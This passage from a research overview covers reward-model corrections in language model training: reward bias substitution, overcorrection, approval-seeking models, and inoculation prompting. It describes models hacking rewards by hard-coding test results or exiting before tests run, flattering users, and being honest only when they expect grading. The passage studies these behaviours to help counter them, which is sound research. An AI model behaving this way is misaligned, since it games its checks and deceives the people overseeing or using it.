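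Developers can also prevent such weights from arising. The researchers refitted the reward, requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. The rankings still determine how much each behaviour matters, but they can no longer give an undesirable behaviour a positive weight. The results were broadly similar. Because the rule allows weights of zero, by itself it may stop rewarding sycophancy without discouraging it. Sycophantic answers can still score well if they tend to have other features that the rubric rewards.

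A rubric can also leave out the information a reward model would need to learn an error. The researchers added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed much of the bias on to the policy, but rubric-based ones passed on little, with or without the sign rule. Their rubric recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

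All these policies learned from existing answers, so they had little opportunity to discover new ways to raise their scores. Gaebler and colleagues warn that when a correction removes optimisation pressure from one behaviour, the pressure could shift to another that the rubric doesn't cover.

### When one error replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model with a length penalty. The penalty subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer. They tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each.

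| Average result | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

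The penalty gave the policy a strong incentive to stop hedging. At λ = 8, leaving out a ten-token expression of doubt gains 0.8 points, plus any points the reward model would have deducted for hedging. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the change.

It is less clear why accuracy fell. Shorter answers also leave less room to work towards a fact, which could lower accuracy even if the policy never learned to sound confident. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

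A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In their training runs, however, the length penalty caused no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

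### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal substitution

Researchers usually test a correction by rescoring a fixed set of answers, but the policy trains on answers it generates itself. If researchers estimate the link between length and reward on the fixed set and then subtract it, the link disappears there by construction, while the estimated links with other features stay the same.

Suppose a developer corrects a reward model with a length penalty and uses it to train two different starting policies. One pads its answers but rarely hedges, while the other writes compactly and hedges when unsure. The penalty leads the first to drop its padding and the second to drop its hedges. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because neither policy wrote those answers.

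Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward model, correction and test set lead to four different outcomes.

| | Other unwanted features don't change | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

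Any statistic that researchers could compute from the test set has the same value in all four cases, even if they know the true reward of every answer in it. Adding more answers of the same kind would not help them distinguish the cases.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Its proof relies on the idealised assumptions that rewards are linear, features are normally distributed, and training reaches the exact optimum for a given β. It also keeps the test answers fixed while the starting policy varies, which matches standard benchmarks but not tests on answers sampled from the policy in question.

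A calibration method by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after calibration. Three of them had a stronger length preference than before. For one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

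Shinoda and colleagues also tested this method and found signs of overcorrection. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better answer had the more elaborate style, and rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where its style was plainer. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

### Testing the trained policy

The remedy is to compare the policies produced by the original and corrected rewards. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true reward and every relevant unwanted feature in both policies is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, then reporting correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also advise repeating the test with two starting models from different families. Researchers should also report how the correction changes the overall scale of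 the scores, because the effect of β depends on that scale.

This second theorem assumes that researchers can measure true reward, that they know which features are irrelevant to quality, and that no tracked feature duplicates another. For open-ended questions, nobody can measure true reward exactly, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins such as factual accuracy. A policy might also develop a habit they don't track, so they could conclude at most that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

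Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found this evidence for none of them. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or when the team repeated the tests. Twelve of the other 25 improved the reported results from a trained policy or best-of-N selection, but lacked the necessary measurements of other features. The remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on quality in this way. All 30 lacked measurements of confidence in the resulting answers.

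The five include the method of Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, even though this method improved results with four of the five reward models. Some of the 30 corrections may work as intended, but the published evidence doesn't rule out substitution.

### When a model pursues approval

Training on a corrected reward can make flattery rarer if it is a habit, through the same process that made it common. But if a model flatters people to win its grader's approval, the correction may change its behaviour without changing that aim. Similarly, a shop assistant who compliments customers to get good marks stops when the marks start to reward speed, because he still wants good marks.

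*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* presents the argument in more detail. Suppose a grader penalises lies. A model that cares about honesty and a model that cares about approval both tell the truth, so they earn the same reward, and training has no basis for favouring the honest one. The approval-seeking model may learn only that this grader penalises lies in this setting. It could then lie in a setting where it expects a different judgement.

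Adding more varied training situations may not help, because a model that predicts its graders correctly scores well in all of them.

The promise experiment supports part of this argument, because the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about grading. But the researchers changed those beliefs with documents and did not penalise any lies, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty would have taught the model. More direct evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues. In that study, training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

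One reply is that a better reward also removes the incentive to misbehave. A model that wants approval will be honest if it knows that graders reward honesty. The promise experiment also supports this reply, since the late checkpoint rarely broke its promise when it believed graders rewarded honesty. A developer who only wants a chatbot to stop flattering users may not care why it stops.

The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the grading. Unlike a model with a habit, a model that pursues approval has a reason to look for the errors that remain after a correction. It also has no approval to win when it believes that nobody is checking. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of a model's work is graded, and graded correctly.

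Researchers could test the argument by penalising a late o3 checkpoint for breaking promises until it stopped. They would then teach one copy that graders still penalise broken promises and another that graders now reward completing the task by any means. If only the second copy went back to breaking promises, the penalty had mainly taught the model what graders wanted. If both copies kept their promises, the penalty had probably changed more than the model's beliefs about what graders wanted.

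### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward or data in place and changes the instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned models on answers with a known fault and added a request for that fault to every training prompt. For example, they asked for code that would pass the supplied test but fail on other inputs. They removed the request when they used the model. The hope is that the model learns to cheat only when asked.

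This may work because a model that already cheats on request has less to learn from an example of requested cheating. In four of the five cases the researchers checked, requests that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well.

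When every coding example contained a hack, two of the four requests tested on Qwen 2 7B still produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original. The method also reduced toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

The sycophancy experiment trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems in which the user's proposed solution was always correct and the answer praised the user and agreed. The model learned to endorse wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Training prompts that requested praise reduced praise in the model's later answers, but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong solutions. Developers may therefore need a separate request for each form of sycophancy.

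Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique and found that a single system prompt added to the training data could limit unwanted side effects of finetuning. Both groups used supervised finetuning, where the examples are fixed. In reinforcement learning, permission to cheat can also make the model cheat more during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models were trained on arithmetic puzzles that had a loophole. They exploited it nearly 100% of the time with a hint in the prompt, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the hint.

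Anthropic tried the technique in its November 2025 experiment on production coding environments. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), it reduced the broader misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75–90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but also cites later work that found it gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

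*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that the fault may also return under unrelated prompts, and that the technique can hinder the learning of wanted behaviour. It proposes adding a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the fault in several contexts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that statements worded like the training request triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the request with a temporary addition to the network's weights, which users cannot reproduce by typing.

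Wichers and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In two of the six models they tested, the technique made the model more willing to misbehave on request, and early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Developers also have to know about a fault before they can ask for it, so they couldn't inoculate a model against, for example, an undiscovered preference for triple spaces.

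The technique also does not necessarily remove a desire for approval. If the prompt requests an exploit that the grader also rewards, a model that obeys users and a model that pursues reward will both use it, so training again does not favor one over the other. But the request can change the meaning of the exploit, because using it no longer goes against what the user wants.

Changing that meaning by training on documents has been less successful. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected results or exiting before the tests ran. The documents did not protect the model against the wider misalignment that can follow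 from learning to hack.
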